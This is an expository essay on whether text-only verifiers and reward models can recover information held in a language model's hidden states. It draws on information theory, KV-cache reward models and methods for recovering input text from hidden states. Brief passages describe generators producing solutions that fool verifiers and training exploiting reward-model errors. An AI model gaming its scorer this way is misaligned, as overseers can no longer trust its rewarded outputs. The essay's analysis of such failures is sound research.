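# Can verifiers and reward models that see only outputs learn what is in a model's hidden states?

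## What a verifier sees and what the generator computes

A verifier is a model or program that judges whether a language model's output is correct. A reward model scores outputs, and developers use the scores to choose among several outputs or to train the language model further. The terms overlap, and *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, treats "verifier" as another name for a reward model. Most verifiers and reward models receive only the prompt and the finished text. For every word or piece of a word in that text, the generator (the language model that wrote it) computes a vector of thousands of numbers in each of its layers. These vectors are called hidden states, and they are not part of the output.

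How much can a scorer that reads only text learn about those hidden states? This matters in practice because hidden states might reveal an error, or something else about the generator, that the text does not show. In principle, no amount of training can teach a scorer to find information about the generator in text that lacks it.

### One question through a generator

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and sixteen people share them equally. The task is to find how many cookies each person eats. There are 96 cookies, so the answer is 6.

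Software splits the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The generator looks up a vector for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward network. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions. It compares a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at every position so far, turns the matches into weights, and sums the "value" vectors at those positions using these weights. The feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their results to a running vector at each position, so the hidden state builds up layer by layer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this process in detail.

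After the last layer, the generator multiplies the running vector *h* at the final position by a matrix *W* that has one column for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each possible next token a raw score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

*p* = softmax(*hW*)

Softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose the generator has just written "96 / 16 =" and its vocabulary has only three entries, 6, 8 and 5, with scores of 5, 3 and 2. Their probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

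The software now draws one token at random according to these probabilities. *Transformer Explainer* (2024), an interactive teaching tool, lets users vary the settings that shape the draw. Temperature divides the scores before the softmax, so a temperature of 0.5 would raise the probability of 6 from 0.84 to 0.98. Top-k sampling allows only the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p sampling allows only the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. The software adds the chosen token to the text, the generator takes it as its next input, and the cycle repeats until the answer ends. A reader sees the "6" but not the probability of 0.11 that the generator gave to 8.

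### What remains after generation

Attention needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every step, so the software stores them in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. Each key and each value is a linear projection of a hidden state, which the generator computes by multiplying the state by one learned matrix for the key and another for the value (*InfoFlow KV*, 2026). *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) divides the work into two phases. During prefill, the generator processes the whole prompt and fills the cache. During decoding, each step reads the entire cache and adds the new token's keys and values in every layer.

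*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) calculates the size of the cache for several models. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers with 8 key-value heads each and 128 numbers per head, at two bytes per number. Counting keys and values separately, that makes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token. DeepSeek-V2, which stores a compressed vector instead of full keys and values, needs 69,120 bytes per token. Naming one token in a vocabulary of 131,072 entries takes only 17 bits. But the generator computes the cache from the tokens, so the cache's larger size doesn't mean it contains more information than they do.

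The cache is also not a full copy of the hidden states. By Singh's dimensions, the running vector in Llama-3-70B has 8,192 numbers, while the keys and values of one layer together have 2,048, a quarter as many. Each layer computes its keys and values from its input, so the cache doesn't include the last layer's output. That output is the vector used to compute the next-token probabilities, and it has to be saved separately if someone wants to keep it.

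The software normally overwrites the running vectors, queries, attention weights and probabilities as it generates text. The cache lasts longer, but according to Li and colleagues, serving systems traditionally freed it when the request ended. Many newer systems keep parts of it so that a later request with the same opening can reuse them. Only the text reliably survives, so text reward models work from that. In *KV-PRM*, Kuang, Jin and colleagues (2026) object to the computation this requires, because such a model must encode the entire text from scratch even though generation has already produced a cache. Their own reward model reads the cache instead.

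### How scorers judge an answer

The simplest scorer is a rule. A program extracts the final number, compares it with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0; for code, it compiles the code and checks that it works. Rules can reject a correct answer that comes in an unexpected form, so developers then train a model to judge whether the answer and the reference mean the same thing. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning in mathematics and engineering, points out that both kinds of scorer miss faulty reasoning when they check only the outcome.

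When no reference answer is available at the time of use, the scorer has to judge the solution itself. Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier to do this. They fine-tuned a generator on GSM8K, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. They then trained a second language model to predict the label from the problem and the solution. This verifier computes its prediction by rescaling the raw score of one reserved token in the vocabulary. On a new problem, the generator produces 100 solutions and the system returns the one the verifier scores highest. This is best-of-N selection, which takes a prompt *x* and candidate answers *y*₁ to *y*ₙ and returns the *y* with the largest score *f*(*x*, *y*).

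With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter generator without a verifier. Accuracy with the smaller models rose as the number of candidates increased to about 400, then declined. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the decline to solutions that fool the verifier, since sampling more candidates produces more of them.

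An outcome reward model like this one gives the whole solution a single score, while a process reward model scores each step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions and trained a model to predict the labels. They scored each solution by multiplying the predicted probabilities that its steps were correct. Three steps with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.40 would score about 0.39, and the low third probability shows that the third step is probably wrong. The model selected a correct answer by best-of-N for 78.2 percent of 500 test problems from MATH, a harder set of competition problems. It clearly beat the team's outcome model, though the two were trained on different data.

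Human labels are expensive. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes an automatic substitute. A model continues the solution many times from a given step, and the step's label is the fraction of continuations that reach the reference answer. This label measures the chance of success from that step rather than whether the step is valid. The same overview covers generative verifiers, which write out an analysis before giving a verdict. The analysis is limited to the text, but it can check individual steps even when the verdict concerns only the outcome, as *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates.

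Best-of-N leaves the generator unchanged, whereas in reinforcement learning a training algorithm uses the scorer's ratings of the generator's answers to adjust its weights, so that highly rated answers become more likely. *VeriGate* (2026), which combines outcome and process rewards, describes the trade-off between them. Outcome rewards are reliable if the check is sound, but they give little information about which steps helped. Process rewards give more detailed feedback, but they come from a learned model that makes errors, and training can push the generator towards answers that exploit those errors.

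### Probes and AUROC

To find out what a hidden state contains, researchers usually start with a probe, a small classifier that takes the state as its input. The simplest probe computes σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where *h* is the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, *w* and *b* are learned numbers, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The researcher runs the generator on many problems, saves *h* each time, labels the answers as right or wrong, and fits *w* and *b* to predict those labels. If the probe also predicts correctness on new problems, the state holds information about correctness that a simple classifier can extract. This doesn't show whether the generator uses that information.

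*HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) trains a reward model of about two million parameters on the generator's last-layer hidden states at the end of each reasoning step, and uses it as a verifier to rank candidate solutions.

The usual measure for probes and verifiers is AUROC, the chance that a scorer ranks a random correct item above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three correct solutions score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and three wrong ones score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The correct solution scores higher in six of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. Best-of-six selection still fails because the top score belongs to a wrong solution, so a good AUROC doesn't guarantee good selection.

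A scorer that only recognises easy problems will do well when the pairs mix solutions to different problems, but this doesn't help it choose among answers to the same problem. Li and Zhu avoid this by computing AUROC within each problem's candidates and averaging over problems.

### What a scorer can have access to

Between the bare text and the whole generator lie several intermediate cases, here in order of increasing access.

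| Access | What the scorer can use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One text | The prompt and a single answer | The verifier of Cobbe and colleagues |
| Many sampled texts | How often the generator gives each answer | Majority voting, a baseline in Lightman and colleagues |
| Token probabilities | How probable each token was when the generator chose it | Ranking by log-probability, a baseline in Kuang and colleagues |
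| Hidden states | The vectors inside the layers, or the cached keys and values | The reward model of Li and Zhu |
| Weights | The means to run the generator on any text | Re-encoding a finished answer with the generator itself |

The levels are not strictly nested. The hidden states behind one answer do not include the other answers the generator might have given, and a scorer needs the matrix *W* to turn last-layer states into token probabilities. Unless a source specifies more, "output" means the first level, a single sampled text.

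A learned text verifier is usually a language model too, and it computes its own hidden states as it processes a solution. Cobbe and colleagues started their verifier from a copy of the generator, which worked slightly better than starting from the original pretrained model. Training then changed the copy's weights, so the same cookie solution produces different vectors in the two networks. A successful verifier also may not need to repeat the generator's computation. In their tests, a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and they suspected that verifiers often rely on rather coarse heuristics.

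### Three different targets

What a text verifier can learn depends on what it has to predict. If the target is correctness, such as whether 6 is the right number of cookies, a checker can do the arithmetic without access to any neural network.

Another target is what the generator internally represents, such as whether its hidden states already encoded the number 6 before it wrote the first line of working. The generator could write the same text whether it reached the number step by step or had it early and produced the working afterwards.

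The remaining target is how the generator would behave on other prompts, such as whether it would still answer 6 if the user insisted that the answer was 8. The solution records only one run, on a prompt where the user did not insist on 8.

Success on one of these targets is weak evidence of success on the others. A verifier might judge every cookie problem correctly because it has learned arithmetic, without learning anything about the generator. Most comparisons of text verifiers with hidden-state verifiers test how well they judge correctness, so better performance by either kind does not by itself show what a text verifier can learn about the generator's internal state.

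No function of the output carries more information about the internal state than the output itself does, however large the verifier is and however long it trains. This limit follows from the data processing inequality, a standard result of information theory. "Output-space bound" is a descriptive label for the limit, not the name of a theorem. How much the limit excludes is less clear, because the generator computes its hidden states from tokens, and the verifier can read most or all of those tokens too.

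## The limit on what outputs can reveal

Information theory measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. The measure starts from entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable. If *S* takes each value *s* with probability *p*(*s*), its entropy is H(*S*) = −Σ *p*(*s*) log₂ *p*(*s*). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(*S*|*O*) is the average uncertainty about *S* that remains once *O* is known. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

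I(*S*;*O*) = H(*S*) − H(*S*|*O*)

Mutual information is never negative, is the same in both directions, and is zero only when the two variables are independent. It does not depend on how much computation is needed to extract the information. If working out a fact about the generator from a text would take centuries of calculation, that fact is still fully included in the mutual information.

### The inequality and its proof

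Let *S* be some feature of the generator's internal state, *O* the output, and *V* the verifier's score. Suppose that *S* affects *V* only through *O*, so that once *O* is fixed, *S* and *V* are independent. Mathematicians write this as *S* → *O* → *V* and call it a Markov chain. The data processing inequality then holds:

I(*S*;*V*) ≤ I(*S*;*O*)

Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, a set of lecture notes, proves this from the chain rule for mutual information. The chain rule splits the information that *O* and *V* together carry about *S*, and it can do so in either order:

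I(*S*;*O*,*V*) = I(*S*;*O*) + I(*S*;*V*|*O*)

I(*S*;*O*,*V*) = I(*S*;*V*) + I(*S*;*O*|*V*)

The term I(*S*;*V*|*O*) is what the score adds about *S* for someone who already has the output. In a Markov chain it is zero. Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives

I(*S*;*V*) = I(*S*;*O*) − I(*S*;*O*|*V*)

and since the subtracted term cannot be negative, the inequality follows.

The subtracted term is the information about *S* that the verifier discards. It can be zero even when the score is much shorter than the text. Tulsiani gives the example of a coin with one of two known biases, where the number of heads in a series of tosses reveals as much about the bias as the full sequence does. A single score could likewise keep everything a text reveals about *S*, but it could not contain more.

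A verifier normally also reads the prompt, which may be informative because a generator is more likely to recall the answer to an easy question. One can either count the prompt as part of *O* or hold it fixed and use the conditional inequality I(*S*;*V*|*X*) ≤ I(*S*;*O*|*X*), where *X* is the prompt. *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics* (2026) uses this conditional version in a proof about learning with side information.

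### An example with one hidden bit

Suppose a generator answers a factual question, and *S* records whether it recalled the fact or guessed. Each happens half the time. The answer sounds confident with probability 0.9 if the generator recalled the fact and 0.7 if it guessed. Tone is the verifier's only clue: it does not know which answers are right, and it cannot run the generator to recompute the hidden states from the text. The four combinations have these probabilities:

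| Tone | Recalled | Guessed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Hesitant | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

When an answer sounds confident, the probability that the model recalled it is 0.45 / 0.80, or about 0.56. When it sounds hesitant, the probability is 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25. The best verifier therefore labels confident answers "recalled" and hesitant ones "guessed", and it is right with probability 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60, compared with 0.50 if it ignored the text.

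The text reduces the uncertainty about *S* from 1 bit to about 0.953 bits, so it carries about 0.047 bits of information. Reading *S* directly would give the whole bit.

More training data cannot raise the 60 percent limit. A verifier trained on few examples may not have learned that hesitant answers are usually guesses, and more examples will correct that. Once it has the right probabilities, it can learn nothing more from the tone. It could beat 60 percent by luck on twenty answers, but not on average over many.

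The same holds for a larger verifier, because its weights are fixed before the new answer arrives and contain no information about what happened inside the generator as it produced that answer. Random choices that the verifier makes while judging do not help either, since they are independent of *S*. With several judges, *V* becomes the full list of their verdicts, and the same proof applies. A panel of five may do better than its individual members if they make different mistakes, but it cannot exceed 60 percent because they all read the same text. Asking the generator for further answers could change this limit, because it changes *O*.

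A verifier's training and size still affect how close it comes to the limit. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) makes the general point that the inequality caps the available information, but different methods with finite resources can extract different parts of it. A large verifier outperforming a small one on the same texts is therefore consistent with the inequality.

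### From bits to errors

Fano's inequality turns remaining uncertainty into a minimum error rate. If *S* has *M* possible values and a verifier that sees only *O* guesses wrongly with probability *p*ₑ, then

H₂(*p*ₑ) + *p*ₑ log₂(*M* − 1) ≥ H(*S*|*O*)

where H₂(*p*ₑ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *p*ₑ. The left side is the most uncertainty that can remain if the error rate is *p*ₑ. It allows for not knowing whether the guess is wrong and, if it is, for not knowing which of the other *M* − 1 values is right.

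In the example *M* is 2, so the second term vanishes and H₂(*p*ₑ) must be at least 0.953. The error rate is therefore at least 37.3 percent, and accuracy is at most 62.7 percent. The true maximum is 60 percent, so Fano's inequality is slightly loose here. Tulsiani notes that it is most useful when there are more than two possibilities. Suppose a generator could be in any of 1,024 equally likely internal states, which is 10 bits of uncertainty, and the text reveals 3 bits. Seven bits remain, so a verifier that tries to name the state will be wrong at least 60 percent of the time.

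### What a noisy signal is worth

Bits and error rates don't fully measure how useful a signal is, because some mistakes are worse than others. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) compared signals by the losses a decision-maker can achieve with them. He proved that if someone with one signal can imitate another by adding randomness, without knowing the true state, then the first signal is at least as useful as the second, whatever the possible actions and losses.

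This applies twice to a text verifier. Someone who knew *S* could imitate the text's tone by tossing a coin weighted 0.9 or 0.7, so knowing *S* is at least as good as reading the tone. Someone who has the text can compute the score, so the text is at least as good as the score for a reader who can make full use of the text.

Suppose a user can either trust an answer or check it, and loses 1 unit by checking or 2 units by trusting a guess. Without the tone, always trusting and always checking both lose 1 unit on average. Trusting confident answers and checking hesitant ones reduces the average loss to 0.9, while a user who could read *S* would lose 0.5. If trusting a guess loses 3 units instead, the user should check every answer regardless of tone, so the tone doesn't help with the decision even though it still carries 0.047 bits about *S*.

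Blackwell also proved the converse for two possible states, such as recalled and guessed. If one signal is at least as good as another for every decision, then whoever has the first can imitate the second. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) showed that, with two states, the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error, which here are mistaking a guess for recall and mistaking recall for a guess.

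Many pairs of signals have no such ranking. A different generator might cite a source in 20 percent of its recalled answers and never when it guesses. The citation carries about 0.11 bits, more than twice as much as the tone, yet the best accuracy is again 60 percent. If trusting a guess incurs a loss of 3 units, the citation reduces the average loss from 1 to 0.9, while the tone doesn't reduce it at all. If the loss is 1.5 units, only the tone helps, reducing the average from 0.75 to 0.725. Text that reveals more bits about the generator is therefore not always more useful.

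### Information from outside the output

All of this assumes that *S* affects the score only through the output. A similar assumption fails in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026), an analysis of how much generated text leaks about private data. At each step the software picks the allowed token with the highest value in a vector *R*, but which tokens are allowed depends on other variables. Since the token isn't a function of *R* alone, a limit on what *R* reveals does not automatically limit what the tokens reveal.

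A verifier can also use inputs besides the output, such as reference answers, search tools, proof checkers or knowledge of the world. If *K* stands for all these other inputs, the limit becomes I(*S*;*V*) ≤ I(*S*;*O*,*K*).

Much of this outside information concerns correctness. If the verifier in the example can look up the answer, and recalled and guessed answers are right equally often whatever their tone, it will judge correctness perfectly, perhaps better than the generator could. Its accuracy at telling recalled answers from guessed ones will still be 60 percent.

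Outside information can, however, help reveal the internal state. Suppose recalled answers are right 90 percent of the time and guesses 50 percent, independently of tone. Tone and correctness together then carry about 0.19 bits about *S*, and the best accuracy rises to 73 percent. Tulsiani describes a more extreme case, with three bits in which any two are independent but together determine the third. In our example, this would be a generator that is right half the time whether it recalls or guesses, and sounds confident only when it recalls correctly or guesses wrongly. Neither the tone nor the answer key alone reveals anything about *S*, but together they reveal it completely.

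Whether a tool adds information or only saves computation depends on the question. The correct answer to an arithmetic problem follows from the problem itself, so a calculator adds no mutual information, though it helps a verifier that cannot multiply. The result of a laboratory experiment may not follow from anything in the text, in which case measuring it adds information. Zenil and colleagues include experiments, proof checkers and executable specifications among the outside criteria that a self-improving system needs. They warn that if one family of models produces the answers, the targets and the judgements, rising scores may reflect growing agreement within the family rather than growing competence.

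*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three requirements for a verifier. Its acceptances must track the truth, checking an answer must take far less work than producing one, and a generator trained against it must not be able to get reward for false claims. The paper claims that such verifiers exist today only where proof checkers, program execution or the rules of a game apply. Even there, running a program against a set of tests shows only that it passes those tests. In the paper's simulation of best-of-N selection, a verifier whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality achieved 50.2 percent of a perfect verifier's gain when choosing from 4,096 candidates. Adding candidates increased the gain but did not close the relative gap with a perfect verifier.

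### What labels from hidden states can teach

Outside information may also be available only during training. *VeriBound* (2026) studies reward models trained on step labels from formal tools such as Z3, which solves logical constraints, and Isabelle, which checks proofs. Developers can then apply these reward models to problems that the tools may not be able to handle. The reward models must then judge each reasoning step using only the step itself and what they learned in training.

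The labels could also come from the generator's hidden states. Suppose a researcher uses a probe to label 10,000 past answers as recalled or guessed and trains a text verifier on those labels. From them, the verifier can learn how *O* relates to *S*, including that this generator's confident answers are recalled about 56 percent of the time, which it might never have learned otherwise. But it has no label for a new answer, and in the example it is still right only 60 percent of the time.

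Such a verifier could do better on questions that differ in subject. It might learn from the labels that the generator usually recalls capital cities and usually guesses the names of mayors, and then use both the question and the tone as clues. This is consistent with the limit as long as *O* includes the prompt. As with correctness, a verifier could score well on a test that mixes subjects without being able to distinguish recall from guessing on any one question.

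### Reliability ceilings

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applies the inequality to the generator's answers. For a prompt *X* and a reference answer *Y*, Majumdar defines a reliability ceiling:

*R*\* = I(*X*;*Y*) / H(*Y*)

The ceiling is the share of the uncertainty about the answer that the prompt removes. If eight answers are equally likely beforehand and the prompt narrows them to two, it removes 2 of the 3 bits and the ceiling is 0.67. The best possible guess is then right only half the time, so the ceiling is not a measure of accuracy.

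The theorem holds because the prompt *X* determines the generator's internal representation *T*, and *T* determines the output. *T*, the output, and anything computed from the output therefore carry no more information about the reference answer *Y* than *X* does. Majumdar assumes that the generator sees only the prompt and that, given the prompt, the randomness in sampling is independent of the reference answer. Retrieved documents and tools break the first assumption, and a second theorem shows that they can raise this limit by supplying missing context. They cannot remove uncertainty that comes from taste, as in creative writing, where there is no fixed correct answer.

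Majumdar compares this theory with published benchmark scores, using a saturation index that is high when the leading models score almost the same. Most writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, and all but one were highly saturated. The saturated mathematics benchmarks had near-perfect top scores. This pattern fits the theory, but models can also have similar scores because they share training methods or because the scoring is crude.

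How to count knowledge that the generator lacks is also open to question. Majumdar treats it as context missing from the prompt, which lowers the ceiling for factual questions. But if the facts are fixed and the question has one answer, the prompt determines that answer, so the ceiling is 1 even for a generator that has never encountered the fact.

The main difference for text verifiers is that Majumdar's theorem limits how much the output reveals about the reference answer, but not how much it reveals about the internal representation, which appears in the middle of the chain.

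### Evaluation without ground truth

*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) uses the inequality to evaluate AI systems when no reference answer is available. Two systems each receive a signal about the same source, such as an article to summarise, and each writes a report. A language model acting as a critic judges whether the two reports come from the same source, rather than which is better. Distorting a report can only reduce the information it shares with the other, so distortion should not raise a system's expected score.

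Their preferred measure replaces Shannon's mutual information with one based on total variation distance, which also obeys the data processing inequality. They estimate it by giving the critic real pairs and shuffled pairs. The score is the share of real pairs the critic accepts, plus the share of shuffled pairs it rejects, minus 1. If the critic accepts 80 percent of the real pairs and rejects 70 percent of the shuffled ones, the score is 0.5.

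Across ten text-generation tasks, information-based measures distinguished pairs of faithful reports from pairs containing a problematic one with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.77. When Robertson and Koyejo altered the reports to confuse the evaluation, the total variation measure stayed above 0.70, while language models asked to judge quality scored between 0.54 and 0.67.

The guarantee assumes that each system only processes its own signal and that the systems share no source of randomness. As Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge, it can fail if systems add unhelpful overlap. For example, two systems that both insert the same unusual phrase could look as if they had read the same article.

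The inequality also holds for the true quantity, but not necessarily for the critic's estimate of it. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, flipping the case of letters raised the estimated score by 7 percent, although a fixed change to the letters cannot add information about the source. The same change reduced the measure's ability to separate good summaries from bad ones by 31 percent.

A summary can also be inaccurate and still share a lot of information with its article, because false claims can appear alongside plenty of evidence of which article was summarized. On news articles, the measure averaged 0.636 for human-written reference summaries and 0.623 for summaries that added conspiracy theories.

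## Whether the text already determines the hidden states

A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, while the token it leads to is a single entry in a vocabulary, so a verifier that reads only tokens seems bound to miss most of what the generator computed. Kuang and colleagues, whose reward model KV-PRM reads the key-value cache, try to prove this. They claim in their first proposition that the cache holds at least as much information about any target as the text does, and generally more.

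### The argument that the cache holds more

The proof treats generation as a Markov chain, *Y* → *H* → *O*. Here *Y* is the target, such as whether the answer is correct, *H* is the cache and *O* is the text. The generator computes the probabilities of the next token from its hidden states, so *Y* can affect the text only through *H*. The data processing inequality then gives

I(*Y*;*H*) ≥ I(*Y*;*O*)

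The two sides are equal only if *H* adds no information about *Y* beyond what *O* provides. Kuang and colleagues argue that this condition generally fails because many states lead to the same token. In the cookie problem, the generator gave the token 6 a score of 5, the token 8 a score of 3 and the token 5 a score of 2. Scores of 9, 1 and 1 would have made 6 almost certain, but the text would have been the same.

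The second part of the proof estimates the size of the advantage. It assumes that each hidden state combines *d* independent directions, and that each direction is present, present with the opposite sign, or absent. That allows 3ᵈ states at each position and 3ᵈᴸ for a sequence of *L* tokens. Since *m* tokens from a vocabulary of *N* entries can distinguish at most *N*ᵐ cases, the number of tokens needed to write out the states as text is

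*m* ≥ *dL* log 3 / log *N*

With 4,096 directions and a vocabulary of 150,000, this comes to about 378 tokens for every token the generator wrote.

### Running the text through the generator again

The inequality is correct, but the case for a strict difference is weaker because it relies on looking at a single token in isolation. Scores of 5, 3 and 2 and scores of 9, 1 and 1 both favour the token 6, but the same generator never produces both after the same preceding text. Fixed weights and a fixed sequence of tokens determine the result of every layer. The only random step is the draw of the next token, which affects later states only through the token drawn, and that token appears in the text.

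Anyone who has the weights can therefore recompute all the hidden states by running the prompt and the finished answer through the generator, which is called re-encoding. In the cookie problem, re-encoding would recover the 0.11 probability that the generator gave to 8.

Let *X* be the prompt. Since *X* and *O* together determine *H*, the chain rule gives

I(*Y*;*X*,*O*,*H*) = I(*Y*;*X*,*O*) + I(*Y*;*H*|*X*,*O*) = I(*Y*;*X*,*O*) + 0

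If the complete text determines the hidden states, the states add no information about any target for someone who has that text. Kuang and colleagues' inequality becomes an equality exactly when the states add no information, a condition they expect to fail in general.

The target can also be a feature *S* of the hidden states, such as whether the generator recalled a fact or guessed. The complete text then determines *S*, so I(*S*;*X*,*O*) equals the entropy of *S*. The 60 percent limit in the earlier example applied because the verifier had only the tone of the answer and could not run the generator. A verifier that had the complete text and could run the generator on it could compute *S* and be right every time.

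KV-PRM's training program re-encodes each stored text by running it through the base model to produce the cache. It then adds a single token, "?", and switches on an adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights. The score is the probability of "+" as opposed to "-" at that position. With texts of 8,192 tokens, re-encoding took 77.4 percent of the processor time in a training step. KV-PRM reads a cache left over from generation only when deployed. If generation put something into the cache that the text could not reproduce, KV-PRM would not have been trained on it. Its good results against text reward models are therefore not evidence that the cache contains extra information.

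In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested recomputation on six models with between 135 million and 4 billion parameters. They generated 30 tokens with the cache, then 30 without it, recomputing the keys and values from scratch. They always took the most probable token, so that random draws could not cause differences. For each model, the two sets of tokens were identical. They also transplanted the running vectors from a run on one task into a run on another, and at every layer the output probabilities exactly matched those of the first run.

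Their proof covers the running vectors entering any layer, including the first. Those vectors determine the output probabilities, and the cache adds no information to them. But the vectors entering the first layer are the ones the generator looks up for each token, so at that layer the proof is about the token sequence itself.

In some layers, each position attends only to a recent stretch of text, called a sliding window. According to Qasim and colleagues, the keys in these layers depend on a token's place in the window, so recomputing them from its place in the whole text gives the wrong result. This affects 29 of the 34 layers in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, though the values still match exactly. Someone who knows the software's settings can work out the token's place in the window.

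### Capacity and information

The ratio of 378 to 1 compares the capacities of the two formats. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 can hold log₂ 150,000, or about 17.2 bits, and a vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits. But a large format can hold very little information. For example, the square root of a whole number from 1 to 8, written to a thousand decimal places, fills a good part of a page. There are only eight such pages, so each one carries at most 3 bits.

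Similarly, there are at most *N*ᴸ sequences of *L* tokens, counting the prompt, and each produces only one set of hidden states in a given generator. The entropy of all the hidden states together is therefore at most *L* log₂ *N*, the same as the maximum for the text. One-token texts can produce at most 150,000 different states. Kuang and colleagues' assumption allows 3⁴⁰⁹⁶, a number with 1,955 digits, but nearly all of these states can never occur after a one-token text. The original sequence already specifies the state at each token for anyone who has the weights, so no one needs 378 tokens to write one down.

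Most tokens also carry far less than 17 bits, because the generator rarely spreads its probability evenly. In the cookie problem, the draw among 6, 8 and 5 has an entropy of about 0.76 bits, which is all the uncertainty this step adds to the text and to the hidden states that follow.

Kuang and colleagues divide a scorer's error into the error of the best possible predictor that reads the cache and the actual scorer's additional error. They argue that the best predictor that reads the cache has no more error than the best one that reads the text. If the complete text determines the cache, the two predictors have equal error. Any advantage from reading the cache must then come from reducing the scorer's additional error, which depends on how well a limited scorer can use its input.

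### Recovering the text from the hidden states

Re-encoding shows that hidden states cannot hold more information than the complete text. They could still hold less if different texts produced the same states. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that the function from a text to the last-layer vector at its final token is almost always injective, meaning that different texts give different vectors.

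The theorem applies to decoder-only transformers, in which each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, with a finite vocabulary and maximum text length. The model's components must be real-analytic, which means that a power series describes them exactly around every point. The weights must start as random draws from a continuous distribution, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, the probability that any two different texts share a final vector is zero.

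Nikolaou and colleagues prove this by taking two different texts and treating the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic because all the model's components are. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that a continuous random draw has zero probability of landing on. Suppose a model had a single weight θ, and two texts gave states of θ² and 3θ. The states would coincide only if θ were exactly 0 or 3.

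The remaining step is to find one setting of the weights for which the distance is not zero. If the texts differ in their last token, the weights can be set to pass that token's vector through every layer unchanged. If they differ only earlier, an attention head can copy the first differing token to the final position.

Training for any finite number of steps has zero probability of moving the weights onto the thin set where texts collide, because each step of gradient descent is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function can stretch or bend regions of possible weights, but outside another negligible set it cannot flatten a region with volume into one with no volume. Since there are only finitely many texts up to a given length, this holds for all pairs at once.

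People can still build collisions on purpose, for example by giving two tokens identical vectors. The proof also doesn't cover activation functions with sharp corners or weights rounded to a few bits.

A more basic limitation is that the theorem concerns exact real numbers, while computers round. A vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values, and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more texts than that at a length of 3,812 tokens. Some long texts must therefore share the same rounded final vector, though finding a pair may be practically impossible. This argument doesn't apply to the full set of hidden states, which gains a new vector with every token.

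Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions. They took 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and other sources, compared about 5 billion pairs in each model, and found no collisions. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two vectors were 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. In two smaller models, they then added every possible next token to each of the ten texts with the closest vectors, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. They again found no collisions, and also found none in three models with weights rounded to four or eight bits. These searches cover a tiny fraction of all possible texts, but they targeted the ones most likely to collide.

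Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm called SIPIT that recovers a text from the model's weights and the hidden state at every position in one layer. Starting with the first position, it runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces the saved state, then fixes that token and moves to the next position. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first, and needs at most *T* × *N* trials for a text of *T* tokens and a vocabulary of *N*. It still works if the saved states contain errors, as long as each error is less than half the distance between the states of the two closest candidates.

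SIPIT recovered every token of 100 texts, each 20 tokens long, from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small. It took 28 seconds per text on average, compared with more than an hour when it tried candidates in random order. It also recovered all 50 ten-token texts from two larger models with four-bit weights, after trying about 0.2 percent of the vocabulary. Recovering a text from the final vector alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

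Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, instead started from a token's vector at each position and adjusted it by gradient descent until the model's last-layer state came close to the saved one. The vector did not have to match a real token during the search, so they then tested the nearest real tokens and chose one. On ten-token texts from GPT-2 Small, this recovered 66.9 percent of texts exactly with up to 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates per token, and 97.5 percent with up to 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates.

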